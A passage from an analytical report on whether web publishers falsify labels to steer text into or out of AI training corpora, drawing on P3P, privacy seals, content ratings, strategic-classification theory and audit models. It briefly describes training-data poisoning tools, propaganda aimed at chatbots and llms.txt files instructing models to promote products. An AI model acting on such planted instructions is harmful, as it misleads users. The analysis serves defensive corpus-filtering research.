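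Google lost little by ignoring the tag, because it could infer a page's subject from its text. It continued to use another self-written label, the description tag, for the short summaries in its search results. Its Search Appliance, which organisations bought to search their own documents, could also match meta tags. Inside an organisation, the people who write tags usually want their colleagues to find the right page, and they have no competitors to outrank.

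### Privacy seals and adverse selection

A privacy seal is a badge on a website showing that an outside body has certified the site. Shoppers, rather than software, relied on these seals, but a seal has much the same weakness as a self-declared label if the certifier takes the applicant's word. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year.

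Such a scheme is open to adverse selection, meaning that it can disproportionately attract the people it is least meant for. A site that spams its customers has more to gain from a badge of trust than a famous shop does. If the badge is easy to get, spammers may be the most eager applicants, and the badge can become a sign that a site is less trustworthy, even if no applicant lies outright.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated safety tests on websites. SiteAdvisor's programs entered a new email address in each form they found and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the software that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites:

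| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most TRUSTe sites passed, but they were more than twice as likely to fail as other sites. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a shopper's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition, since about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

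Certified sites might have failed more often because they were more complex, which gave the tests more to find, so Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads. The association between certification and failure was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant, and it also held after adjusting for traffic and type of domain.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy. Harsh ratings would explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor rated certified sites more harshly than others. The privacy objection does limit the result, because SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules barely restricted. A site could answer all of TRUSTe's questions truthfully and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman discloses that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

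TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from the early years, so he had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did later. The pattern fits the idea that reputable early members make a seal valuable and worse sites then join to profit from it.

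BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined its applicants more closely. Its members did better than other sites, but there were only three failures, so the difference could be due to chance. Close examination was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates in total, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's seal was not a reliable sign of accurate P3P codes either. Leon and colleagues found errors in the codes of 34% of the TRUSTe-certified sites that sent them, about the same rate as in the whole sample.

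### Adult-content ratings

Adult-content ratings differed because many publishers had good reason to label truthfully. PICS, a World Wide Web Consortium standard from the 1990s, let sites declare in a page's code whether the page contained things like nudity or bad language. Parents could set Internet Explorer to block pages based on these ratings. From about 2000, the main vocabulary for these ratings came from the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), a non-profit with wide industry backing.

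Archer, who worked at ICRA for eight years, wrote in *ICRAfail* (2009) that the number of sites that deliberately and persistently mislabelled themselves was "always tiny", because adult sites did not want children as visitors and family sites did not want to be taken for anything else. This is an insider's impression, since ICRA did not monitor labels and heard about inaccurate ones only through reports.

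Some publishers labelled their pages carelessly. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Web content labelling* describes how *The Sun*, a British tabloid, correctly rated its photographs of topless women but gave all its news pages the same mild score, whatever the story. The British Department of Health labelled a page of an inquiry report as free of offensive language, although it quoted a witness swearing. Rating every page properly took a lot of work, and few visitors cared about the ratings.

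ICRA's labelling scheme failed mainly because few publishers used it. Archer doubts that even 10,000 sites ever carried an ICRA label, and most of ICRA's member companies never labelled their sites. Parents could block all unlabelled sites, which would have shut off most of the web, or allow them all, which would have let in most of what they wanted to keep out. Publishers saw that the filters were useless, so they had no reason to add the labels that might have improved them.

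Publishers did label when they got something in return. ICRA offered a link from its own website to anyone who labelled their site and paid $100 a year. About 400 joined, nearly all of them for the link, which could improve a site's position in Google's results. The links lost most of this value after ICRA put a warning page in front of them. The great majority of these members then left and quickly removed their labels.

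The adult industry had more success with a label of its own, RTA, short for "Restricted to Adults". It is a single line of code, identical on every page:

```
<meta name="RATING" content="RTA-5042-1996-1400-1577-RTA" />
```

Site owners don't have to rate anything, and the label served the industry's political need to fend off compulsory labelling. Archer reports that several filtering products recognise it, but gives no figure for how many sites use it. Commercial filters also use lists of known sites and analyse the page itself, so they still work without a label. In *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, a paper for a recent workshop on age restrictions, Archer argues that filters based only on voluntary labels will fail again because most content will be unlabelled.

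### What carries over to corpus filters

How P3P and ICRA failed depended largely on how they treated unlabelled material. Internet Explorer rejected third-party cookies without a P3P code, so sites supplied codes whether or not they were accurate. A corpus limited to openly licensed text creates the same pressure, because publishers must show a licence to be included. Corpora that keep unlabelled pages are more like ICRA, and their main problem is likely to be missing labels.

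Publishers who want to keep their text out of training data have a reason to use opt-out labels accurately, as adult sites did with adult ratings. They may have the opposite incentive with an "AI-generated" label, so the honesty of adult sites doesn't suggest that publishers will label AI writing honestly.

For labels about quality or sensitivity, corpus builders can ignore the label and judge the page from its text, as Google did. But they can't tell from the text whether the owner granted a licence or objects to training, and developers covered by EU law can't simply ignore a valid opt-out.

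Publishers also have less chance to learn how to cheat a corpus filter. An administrator who changed a P3P code could reload the page and see whether the browser accepted the cookie. A publisher who puts a false licence on a page usually can't see the filter, may wait months for the next model, and may never find out whether the text was used. The benefit of getting one more page into a corpus is also uncertain, whereas a working cookie was useful immediately.

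Publishers have so far had little to gain from falsifying most training labels, but that could change. Cranor expected that if a privacy label gave sites a real advantage, more sites would adopt it honestly and more would cheat. The new shared robots.txt signal is mainly a way to opt out, so publishers have little reason to lie. If a label got publishers paid, or made them more likely to appear in AI answers, their incentives would be much closer to those under P3P.

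## When does it pay a publisher to mislabel?

A publisher gains from mislabelling when the benefit of the filter's decision outweighs the downside of the false label. That downside is usually very small, so the answer depends mainly on what the publisher wants and whether any filter reads the label. Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects see the rule and change their features to get a better result, even though changing them has some downside. It helps explain which filters hold up against such gaming and which labels a corpus builder can believe.

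### Who wants text in, and who wants it out

Propagandists have a well-documented reason to want their text in pretraining data. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company sanctioned by the US, UK and EU for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The agency planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape how people and AI chatbots understand politics. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, one project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the reference sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

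The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, relies on volume, republishing posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels and writing nothing itself. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites since June 2023, with about 18,000 more each day. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The network didn't need false labels to get these pages in, because Common Crawl doesn't require labels. It would have a reason to mislabel pages only if corpus builders began to require labels.

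Propagandists may also have less to gain from getting into a training corpus if they can reach voters more easily through the pages that AI assistants retrieve live. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) studied 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

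Marketers want their text in training data for commercial reasons, as with the llms.txt files that contained instructions for models to recommend a product. Some promotional text needs no false label because it gets a favourable one from the site that hosts it. beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) reposts an investigation into edits that partners at a public relations firm ordered for paying clients. Whatever the clients intended, a successful edit gets Wikipedia's open licence and reputation for quality, and both help text pass a filter.

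Poisoners want their text in the training data so that it damages the model. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, gives every forum page hidden links to poisoned text, while robots.txt disallows crawling of that text. This exclusion label is honest, and the poisoner uses it to target only crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Algorithmic Sabotage's *Trapping AI* explains how to feed similar scrapers nonsense from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones.

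Rightholders, benchmark authors and opponents of AI want text kept out of pretraining data. Rightholders may hope to sell a licence, and benchmark authors need models not to have seen the answers. A truthful opt-out or canary string is enough for most of them if developers respect it. They have a reason to mislabel text when they believe that developers ignore truthful labels.

### Fuzzy Canary: a false signal to keep text out

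Fuzzy Canary, a free tool from December 2025, puts this idea into practice by inserting hundreds of links to pornographic websites into a page's code, hidden from human visitors. The developer argues in a Hacker News launch post, reproduced by frontpage, that AI companies ignore robots.txt but that their safeguards will drop a page with such links from the training data. The filter would then classify a gardening blog, for example, as an adult site.

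Search engines could also take the blog for an adult site, and the developer says the links would ruin its search ranking. Fuzzy Canary therefore checks which crawler is requesting the page and leaves the links out for Google and Bing. This doesn't work for static sites, which send every visitor the same prepared file. Commenters pointed out that search engines may penalise sites that show them a different page from the one other visitors see, and that company networks may block a blog that appears to link to pornography. An AI scraper could also pose as Google's crawler, although a site can check the visitor's IP address against the list that Google publishes.

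It is doubtful that the trick keeps anything out of a corpus. A filter that checks a page's own address against a blocklist such as UT1 would not flag the gardening blog. Text extraction may also remove the links before any content filter runs. Fuzzy Canary would work against a model developer who scans the raw code for links to adult sites. One commenter asked whether all AI scrapers respond as Fuzzy Canary's developer expects, and nobody in the thread offered evidence that they do.

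### The basic model

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the standard model of this behaviour. Their opening example is a school that selects children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Once parents know the rule, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. For a corpus filter, the game runs as follows:

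1. The builder commits to a rule that accepts or rejects each page based on its features, including its labels.
2. The publisher sees the rule and may change the page's features, at a cost.
3. The filter judges the changed page. The builder scores a success if the decision was right for the original page.

Hardt and colleagues give acceptance a value of 1 and rejection a value of −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains the publisher 2. A publisher whose page would be rejected therefore makes the cheapest change that would get it accepted, provided that change costs less than 2. The builder chooses the rule first and has to anticipate this response, because a rule that fits last year's pages perfectly can do badly once publishers react to it.

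Later work often replaces the costs with a manipulation graph. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) define this as a network in which each point is a possible set of features, and an arrow runs from x to x′ if a publisher whose page has features x can make it look like x′. For instance, an arrow runs from a page with no licence tag to the same page with one, but there may be no arrow from a page on a month-old domain to the same page on a ten-year-old domain.

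The builder's error is then the strategic loss. For a rule h and a page with true class y, the loss is 1 if h gives the wrong answer after the publisher has made its best move, and 0 otherwise. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, spell out the three ways to lose:

- The page is bad, and the rule accepts it as it stands.
- The page is bad and the rule would reject it, but the publisher can reach a version that the rule accepts.
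- The page is good, the rule rejects it, and the publisher can't reach any version that the rule accepts.

The definition has no penalty for a good page that passes only because its publisher gamed the filter, since the builder cares about what ends up in the corpus and a good page belongs there.

### Why a higher threshold works when faking is costly

Suppose that good pages have at least 51 links from other sites and bad pages have at most 50. A builder who notices this accepts pages with 51 links or more. Publishers learn the rule and can buy links for $10 each. If acceptance is worth $200, a publisher will buy up to 19 links, since 20 would use up the whole gain, so every bad page with 32 to 50 links now gets in.

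The builder can fix this by raising the threshold to 70. A page with 51 links needs 19 more, which cost $190, so its publisher buys them. A page with 50 links needs 20 more, and its publisher gives up. The filter again accepts exactly the good pages, even though many of the link counts are fake. Honest publishers with 51 to 69 links must now pay to get in.

Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this result for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the new position's value minus the old one's, or zero if that difference is negative. No rule then does better than the best threshold on that value, and a builder can find a nearly optimal threshold from a modest number of examples. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable.

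They also tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They gave each of 15 features a rough score for how much changing it would hurt a spammer. Writing more words takes little effort, but removing the web address from an advertisement defeats its purpose. To allow for errors in these scores, they trained the filter with scores that differed from the ones used to simulate the spammers. The filter still beat a standard classifier once the simulated spammers did even a little gaming. Because a program calculated each spammer's best move, the test doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted.

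The same reasoning explains why text is usually harder to fake than a label. A propagandist who rewrites an article to read like neutral reporting may lose the message it was meant to spread, but can add a licence tag without changing the text.

### Why nothing works when the label is free

Suppose the filter looks only at one label, which any publisher can freely add or remove. The manipulation graph then has two points, "labelled" and "unlabelled", with an arrow in each direction. Only four rules are possible: accept everything, reject everything, accept only labelled pages, or accept only unlabelled pages. If every publisher wants to be in the corpus, the last two rules also end up accepting everything, because publishers add or remove the label to match the rule.

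The builder can only keep every page or keep none. If 70% of pages are acceptable, the best possible accuracy is 70%, the same as with no filter. Raising the threshold can't help, because a bad publisher can meet it as easily as a good one.

A label that publishers can change for free doesn't become useful again when the builder adds other features. Hardt and colleagues show that when the cost of a change is a weighted sum of the changes in each feature, the builder can base the rule on the same sum. A feature that is free to change has a weight of zero in that sum, so the builder loses nothing by ignoring it.

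### How false labels change the corpus

In practice only some bad publishers lie. Suppose again that 70% of documents are acceptable, that all of these carry an honest "acceptable" label, and that the filter keeps whatever has the label. If a share s of the bad publishers use the label falsely, and each publisher has one document, the filter keeps 0.7 + 0.3s of all documents. The bad share of the kept corpus is

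0.3s / (0.7 + 0.3s)

| Share of bad publishers who lie (s) | Documents kept | Bad share of the kept corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 10% | 73% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 85% | 17.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% |

The first liars do slightly more damage than the last ones, since each new bad document enters an already larger corpus. Going from no liars to half raises the share of bad documents in the corpus by 17.6 percentage points, and going from half to all adds another 12.4. Even at s = 50%, the filter in this example is better than no filter, because it removes half of the bad documents and no good ones.

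That conclusion depends on every honest publisher using the label, and earlier labelling schemes suggest that most would not. If only a share t of the good publishers label their documents, the bad share of the kept corpus becomes 0.3s / (0.7t + 0.3s). With t = 10% and s = 50%, the bad share is 68%, compared with 30% in the unfiltered collection. The filter lowers the bad share only if s is smaller than t, and TRUSTe's privacy seal failed to meet that condition.

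False exclusion labels make the filter discard good documents. Suppose the bad publishers all label honestly, but 20% of the good ones successfully use something like Fuzzy Canary to get their documents excluded. The filter then keeps 56% of the documents instead of 70%, and all of them are good. The builder loses a fifth of the usable text and may not notice, because nothing in the kept corpus looks wrong. The loss can still skew the corpus if it falls mainly on one kind of publisher.

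### When publishers want different things

The basic model assumes that everyone wants to be accepted. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti et al., 2021) drops this assumption and gives each subject a number r, which can be negative, for how much it values acceptance. Its example is testing for COVID-19, where some people wanted a test and others avoided one because a positive result could cost them their income. On the web, a propagandist has a positive r and a novelist who objects to AI training has a negative one.

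A label can be informative even if changing it takes no effort or money, as long as publishers want different things. If a filter accepts only labelled pages, publishers who want their pages in the training data will add the label and those who don't will leave it off, so the label shows which publishers want to be included. This tells a builder little about quality unless good and bad publishers differ in whether they want to be included. But a permission label is meant to show what the publisher wants, so it can still be accurate.

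Sundaram and colleagues also work out how many examples a builder needs to choose a good rule. That number usually depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. Their strategic VC dimension applies the same definition to the results after everyone has made their best move in response to the rule. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the strategic VC dimension, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples.

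When costs are separable, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any family of rules and any preferences the subjects have. If the cost of a change can differ arbitrarily between subjects, the dimension can be infinite even for linear rules on two features. Publishers' costs vary because a site with a legal department risks more by claiming a false licence than an anonymous site does.

A low strategic VC dimension means that the builder can find the best available rule quickly, but that rule may still be poor. If the filter relies on one label that publishers can set freely, and every publisher wants to be included, any rule will either accept them all or reject them all. The strategic VC dimension is then 1, so the problem is very easy to learn, but the best rule is no better than having no filter.

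### When the builder does not know which lies are possible

A corpus builder rarely has a complete manipulation graph, which shows the positions each subject can reach by gaming. Cohen and colleagues show that gaming doesn't make a learnable family of rules unlearnable, provided each subject can reach only a limited number of other positions, k. If the builder knows the graph, gaming multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly the logarithm of k, so the factor only triples when k grows from 10 to 1,000. Without any limit on k, even very simple families of rules can become impossible to learn.

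The task is harder but still possible when the graph is unknown and the builder has a finite list of candidates, which in the simplest version includes the true graph. The number of extra examples needed grows with k times the logarithm of the number of candidates. The builder must also see each page before and after the change. Archived copies of web pages might sometimes provide the earlier version, but a page that carried a false licence from the start has no correctly labelled version to compare.

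When pages arrive one at a time and the builder learns from each mistake, the number of mistakes also depends on when the builder sees the original page. It grows with the logarithm of k if the builder sees that page before setting the rule, but can grow in proportion to k if the builder has to set the rule first. In the second case, raising k from 10 to 1,000 can multiply the number of mistakes by 100.

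Shao and colleagues study subjects whose ability to cheat varies and is unknown to the builder. If each subject can change its features by any amount up to a personal limit, and the builder sees the original features before choosing a rule, the number of mistakes still grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, which means about ten mistakes for 1,000 rules. If the possible changes follow no such pattern, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules, reaching something on the order of a thousand for the same 1,000 rules.

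All of these guarantees assume that the builder eventually learns the correct label for each example. That may be realistic for a quality label, which a reviewer can check by reading the page, but it is much less realistic for a licence, because the builder may never find out whether the publisher owned the text.

### Labels that publishers leave off

Some publishers get past a filter by leaving out a label. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study this kind of withholding with the example of American college applicants, who can take two admission tests and report only the better score. If every missing score had been withheld, the college could reject everyone who left one out, but some applicants took only one test, and the college can't tell the two groups apart.

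Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if nobody can get a better result by hiding features, meaning that f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some features removed. A filter that drops pages marked "AI-generated" breaks this condition, since the same page does better without the mark. To satisfy it, the builder can reject a marked page only if the filter would also reject the same page unmarked.

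They prove that every truthful classifier is a collection of tests, each requiring certain features to be present, and that it accepts any subject that passes at least one. A truthful corpus filter could accept a page that has a verified licence, or a page with a known author and date, but could never accept a page for lacking something. One of their practical methods adapts logistic regression, which turns weighted features into a probability, so that reporting a feature can only raise the score.

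Their model lets subjects hide features but not invent them, so it suits evidence that a publisher can remove but can't forge, such as a valid cryptographic signature from a trusted party. It doesn't suit an ordinary "human-written" tag, which a publisher can add falsely. If a builder stopped penalising the "AI-generated" mark and rewarded the "human-written" one, publishers would no longer gain by leaving AI-generated text unmarked, but they would gain by tagging it as human-written.

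### Giving a label less weight than the data suggest

A filter that combines many signals into a score doesn't have to trust a label completely or ignore it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight to give data that people can manipulate. One of their examples is a search engine that wants to rank websites by true quality, η, but sees only x, a measure based on the site's text and metadata. A site's owner inflates this measure according to the formula

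x = η + mβγ

Here β is the weight the search engine gives the measure, γ is the owner's skill at gaming it, and m is how easy the measure is to manipulate in general. As the engine gives the measure more weight, owners inflate it more, and it becomes a worse indicator of quality.

In their numerical example, quality and gaming skill vary equally and are unrelated, and m is 1. The errors below follow from their formula if the engine corrects for the average amount of gaming:

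| Weight on the measure | How the search engine arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the measure and treats all sites alike | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps re-estimating until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 1 | Uses the relationship from before anyone gamed the measure | 1.00 |

An engine that uses the weight estimated from old data does no better than one that ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight on fresh data removes most of the error, but the best weight is lower still. Near 0.68, lowering the weight slightly makes the engine use the available data a little less well, but it also discourages gaming, which improves the data. At first, the gain from better data is larger than the loss from using it less well.

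The lower weight is hard to keep, because once the engine uses 0.59 and owners game less, a new analysis of the data would recommend about 0.74. A corpus builder who retrained a quality filter on every new crawl would face the same temptation to raise the weight. A small developer might also gain little by keeping it low, because publishers respond to the combined rules of all developers. Frankel and Kartik similarly point out that a bank that uses credit data less fully than its competitors puts itself at a disadvantage.

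As manipulation gets easier, the best weight to put on a label falls towards zero, which matches the basic model's result for a label that anyone can change for free. Data can stay fully informative despite gaming if better subjects always give up less to get a high score, a condition that goes back to the economist Michael Spence's work on signalling. Open licences may fail this condition as signs of quality, because a newspaper that sells access to its archive loses income by licensing it freely, while a propagandist who wants to be copied loses nothing.

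### Which labels are credible?

These results suggest that a label is informative when it goes against its publisher's interest but not when it serves that interest. This follows from the shares s and t in the worked example, where t is how often publishers use a label when it is true and s is how often they use it when it is false. By Bayes' rule, seeing the label multiplies the odds that it is true by t/s.

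If a false label benefits publishers and has no downside for them, every publisher who could lie does so, and s is 1. Since t can't be more than 1, the label adds no support for the claim. If a false label would hurt the publisher, s is close to zero, and the label is strong evidence even if few honest publishers use it. For instance, with t at 5% and s at 0.1%, the label multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 50.

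The same label can therefore be credible from one publisher and doubtful from another:

| Label | From a publisher who wants text in | From a publisher who wants text out |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated", if the filter drops marked pages | Credible | Doubtful |
| "Human-written", if the filter prefers it | Doubtful | Credible |
| Open licence | Doubtful | Credible, if the publisher owns the text |
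| Adult rating or canary string | Credible | Doubtful |

Fuzzy Canary belongs in the bottom-right corner of the table because its users send an adult-content signal to get their pages dropped. An opponent of AI could similarly label human writing "AI-generated" so that filters discard it. The table omits training opt-outs because they are requests rather than descriptions of the text.

Even when a disclosure of AI use can be trusted, its absence doesn't show that an article was written without AI. In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, disclosures were so rare that removing every article with one would cut the share of articles with AI writing only from 9% to about 8.7%.

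A label can serve its publisher and still be reliable if the publishers for whom it would be false have nothing to gain from using it. Adult ratings worked this way, because family sites had no reason to copy them. A penalty for lying can have the same effect if a builder can detect the lie, for example through audits.

The rule also covers only deliberate lies by the publisher. The Czech shops whose platform opted them out may never have looked at the setting, so their label may go against their interest. A canary string in a comment serves whoever pasted it there, who may not be the publisher. A builder who applies the rule needs to know who wrote the label as well as who owns the site.

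### Do publishers know the rule and act on it?

Most of this theory assumes that publishers know exactly how the filter works. Open projects such as Apertus publish their rules, but the largest companies mostly don't. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. Inferring them is harder with a training corpus, because publishers get little feedback from it.

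Secrecy can also hurt the builder. In the links example, the threshold of 70 works only if honest publishers with 51 to 69 links know they have to buy more. Otherwise, the filter rejects them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models subjects who have only a shared estimate of which rule is in use. The builder can make the filter more accurate by telling them part of the truth, enough to help qualified subjects pass but not enough to help unqualified ones do the same.

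Publishers who don't know a filter's rule act on guesses. The developer of Fuzzy Canary guessed that AI companies drop pages that link to pornography, and anyone who installs the tool risks their search ranking on that guess. The publishers who listed CCBot as denied in llms.txt apparently misjudged what the file does. Such mistakes can lead publishers to mislabel pages when doing so doesn't benefit them, and to miss cases where it would.

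The assumption that publishers weigh costs against gains is more plausible for large operations than for small ones. Suppose adding a false licence to a site's template takes $50 of a programmer's time. On a site with 50,000 pages, that is a tenth of a cent per page. If getting a page into the final corpus is worth ten cents to the owner, the false licence pays once it raises each page's chance of inclusion by more than one percentage point. The owner of a single page would need to gain more than $50 from that page. A network that publishes 18,000 articles a day is therefore much more likely to respond to a new filter than a person with a blog.

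The low uptake of voluntary opt-outs suggests that many small publishers never respond, so the result in which every bad publisher lies is a worst case. But s counts publishers, not documents. If only 5% of bad publishers lie but they produce half of the bad documents, the bad share of the kept corpus is 17.6%, the same as in the worked example when half of all bad publishers lie.

Publishers may also hold back from mislabelling because of what other publishers do. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the model for the harm that one subject's gaming does to the rest. A university may not notice if a few applicants claim to be top of their class, but it may start checking if dozens from the same school do. This restraint is probably weak for licence tags, because thousands of honest publishers use the same Creative Commons link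 and a false use of it doesn't stand out.

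## Can audits and penalties keep labels honest?

Audits can keep labels honest if the builder can recognise a false label and the publisher has something to lose. Much of the web doesn't meet both conditions. The owner of a throwaway domain loses almost nothing when a builder bans it, and a builder often can't find out who owns a text or whether a person wrote it.

### How often a builder has to check

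Suppose a false label is worth g dollars to a publisher and the builder audits it with probability a. If the audit exposes the lie, the publisher loses the g dollars and a further F dollars. On average, the lie is then worth

(1 − a)g − aF

The truth pays when this is zero or less, which means

a ≥ g / (g + F)

If a lie is worth $50, the dataset builder's only penalty is to ban the domain, and a new domain costs $12, then the chance of catching the lie, a, must be at least 50/62, or about 81%, to make lying unprofitable. If the publisher runs an established site and a ban would cost it $950 in future value, a needs to be only 50/1,000, or 5%. At 5%, the owner of the $12 domain would still make $46.90 per lie on average.

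The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a lie. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a proposer who may mislead an auditor, and it uses the probability of detection instead. This combines the chance of an audit with the chance that the audit finds the problem. If auditors recognise only half of all false labels, the builder has to audit the established site 10% of the time, and no audit rate deters the owner of the $12 domain.

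The formula also assumes that the builder checks before training and can still leave the text out. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study audits that come too late for this. In their model, a planner repeatedly gives a resource to whichever participant reports the greatest need for it. The planner can't charge money or take the resource back, but can audit the winner afterwards and exclude liars for good. Participants tell the truth if the audit probability times their expected future winnings is at least the value of one win. For a publisher who keeps the g dollars even when caught, the condition becomes a ≥ g/F:

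| Gain from the lie | Further loss when caught | Audit rate needed before training | Audit rate needed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $12 | 81% | No rate is enough |
| $50 | $950 | 5% | 5.3% |
| $100,000 | $950 | 99% | No rate is enough |

The last row could describe a propaganda campaign that values getting into the corpus so highly that even an established site is worth sacrificing for it.

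Dai and colleagues also design a scheme that audits participants more often when they seldom win or when few rounds remain, because these participants have the least to lose. The number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But it can also grow with the cube of the number of participants, and they assume that nobody can return under a new name. The guarantee is therefore of little use for the web, which has tens of millions of domains.

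### Disposable identities

A builder can ban a domain, but its owner can come back with another one. The owner loses at most the price of a new domain plus any advantage the old one had built up. To make a ban a serious penalty, a builder has to treat established domains better than new ones, for instance by ignoring inclusion labels from any domain less than two years old. A banned publisher would then have to wait two years or buy an older domain, but honest newcomers would have to wait as well.

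Builders could also share their lists of banned domains, so that one false label could get a publisher excluded from several corpora. This would make a wrongful ban more harmful too.

Bans don't deter false exclusion labels, because the publishers who use them want to be left out. If an auditor notices that a gardening blog is using Fuzzy Canary to pass for an adult site, and the builder keeps the text after all, the blogger loses only the benefit of the trick, so F is zero and the required audit rate is 100%. Audits can correct such labels one at a time, but they barely discourage publishers from adding more. For training opt-outs, even correcting the label is legally risky.

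### Dividing a limited number of audits

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, work out whom to audit when there aren't enough audits for everyone. Applied to a corpus, their model has a builder who scores pages partly on features it can observe and partly on what publishers report. False reports cost nothing to make. The builder can audit at most B pages, and a publisher caught lying is rejected and fined. If acceptance is worth 1 and the fine is c, the net gain from a lie is

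1 − (1 + c) × the probability of an audit

This gives the same condition as before, with g = 1 and F = c.

If the builder accepts every page above a threshold, its best policy is to skip pages that would pass whatever their publishers reported, always audit reports that can't be true, and divide the remaining audits evenly at random among the other pages above the threshold. Since every successful lie brings the same reward, publishers who lie would choose whichever claim the builder checked least, so if it rarely audited one kind of open licence, more of them would falsely claim that licence.

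If 1,000 audits are spread over 20,000 pages, each page has a 5% chance of being audited, which is just enough to deter the publisher with $950 to lose. But if honest publishers add the same label to another 80,000 pages, the chance falls to 1% and lying becomes profitable again. The audit budget therefore has to grow as honest publishers adopt the label.

The problem is harder if the builder accepts a fixed number of pages, such as the million with the highest scores. A page's chances then depend on what every other publisher reports, and removing a mislabeled page makes room for another. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with four participants, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Auditing the accepted pages evenly is a reasonable fallback. If the penalty for a lie is 19 times the gain from it, 50,000 audits are enough to deter publishers from lying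 to get any of the million places.

Checking whether any audit policy would make everyone truthful can be even harder. A liar's risk depends on how many other pages the builder has to suspect, so the calculation involves counting all the combinations of reports that could occur. Estornell and colleagues prove that this check is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-hard puzzle, even with only two participants. This is a worst-case result. The threshold version is manageable for several common scoring rules, and builders can often estimate the answer by simulation. If a filter reads a single licence tag, the builder mainly needs to know how many pages carry it.

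The analysis so far covers whether one publisher would gain by lying while everyone else is honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) covers the worst case, in which publishers settle on whichever stable pattern of behaviour hurts the builder most. Suppose that a million publishers have one page each, that 100,000 of them own openly licensed text, and that the established site's figures of $50 and $950 apply to all of them. If the others are honest, 5,000 audits cover 5% of the pages labelled as openly licensed, which is enough to deter any single liar. But if everyone claims an open licence, the same 5,000 audits cover only 0.5% of those pages, and each liar gains $45 on average, which makes lying self-sustaining. To rule this out, the builder needs more than 50,000 audits, or 5% of all publishers.

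### Audits as an alternative to ignoring the label

In the basic model of strategic classification, a label that anyone can change freely is useless when every publisher wants to be included. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (September 2026) that this conclusion depends on the classifier being the decision maker's only tool. In their model, the decision maker also chooses how often to check each feature that people can fake and how severely to punish a fake.

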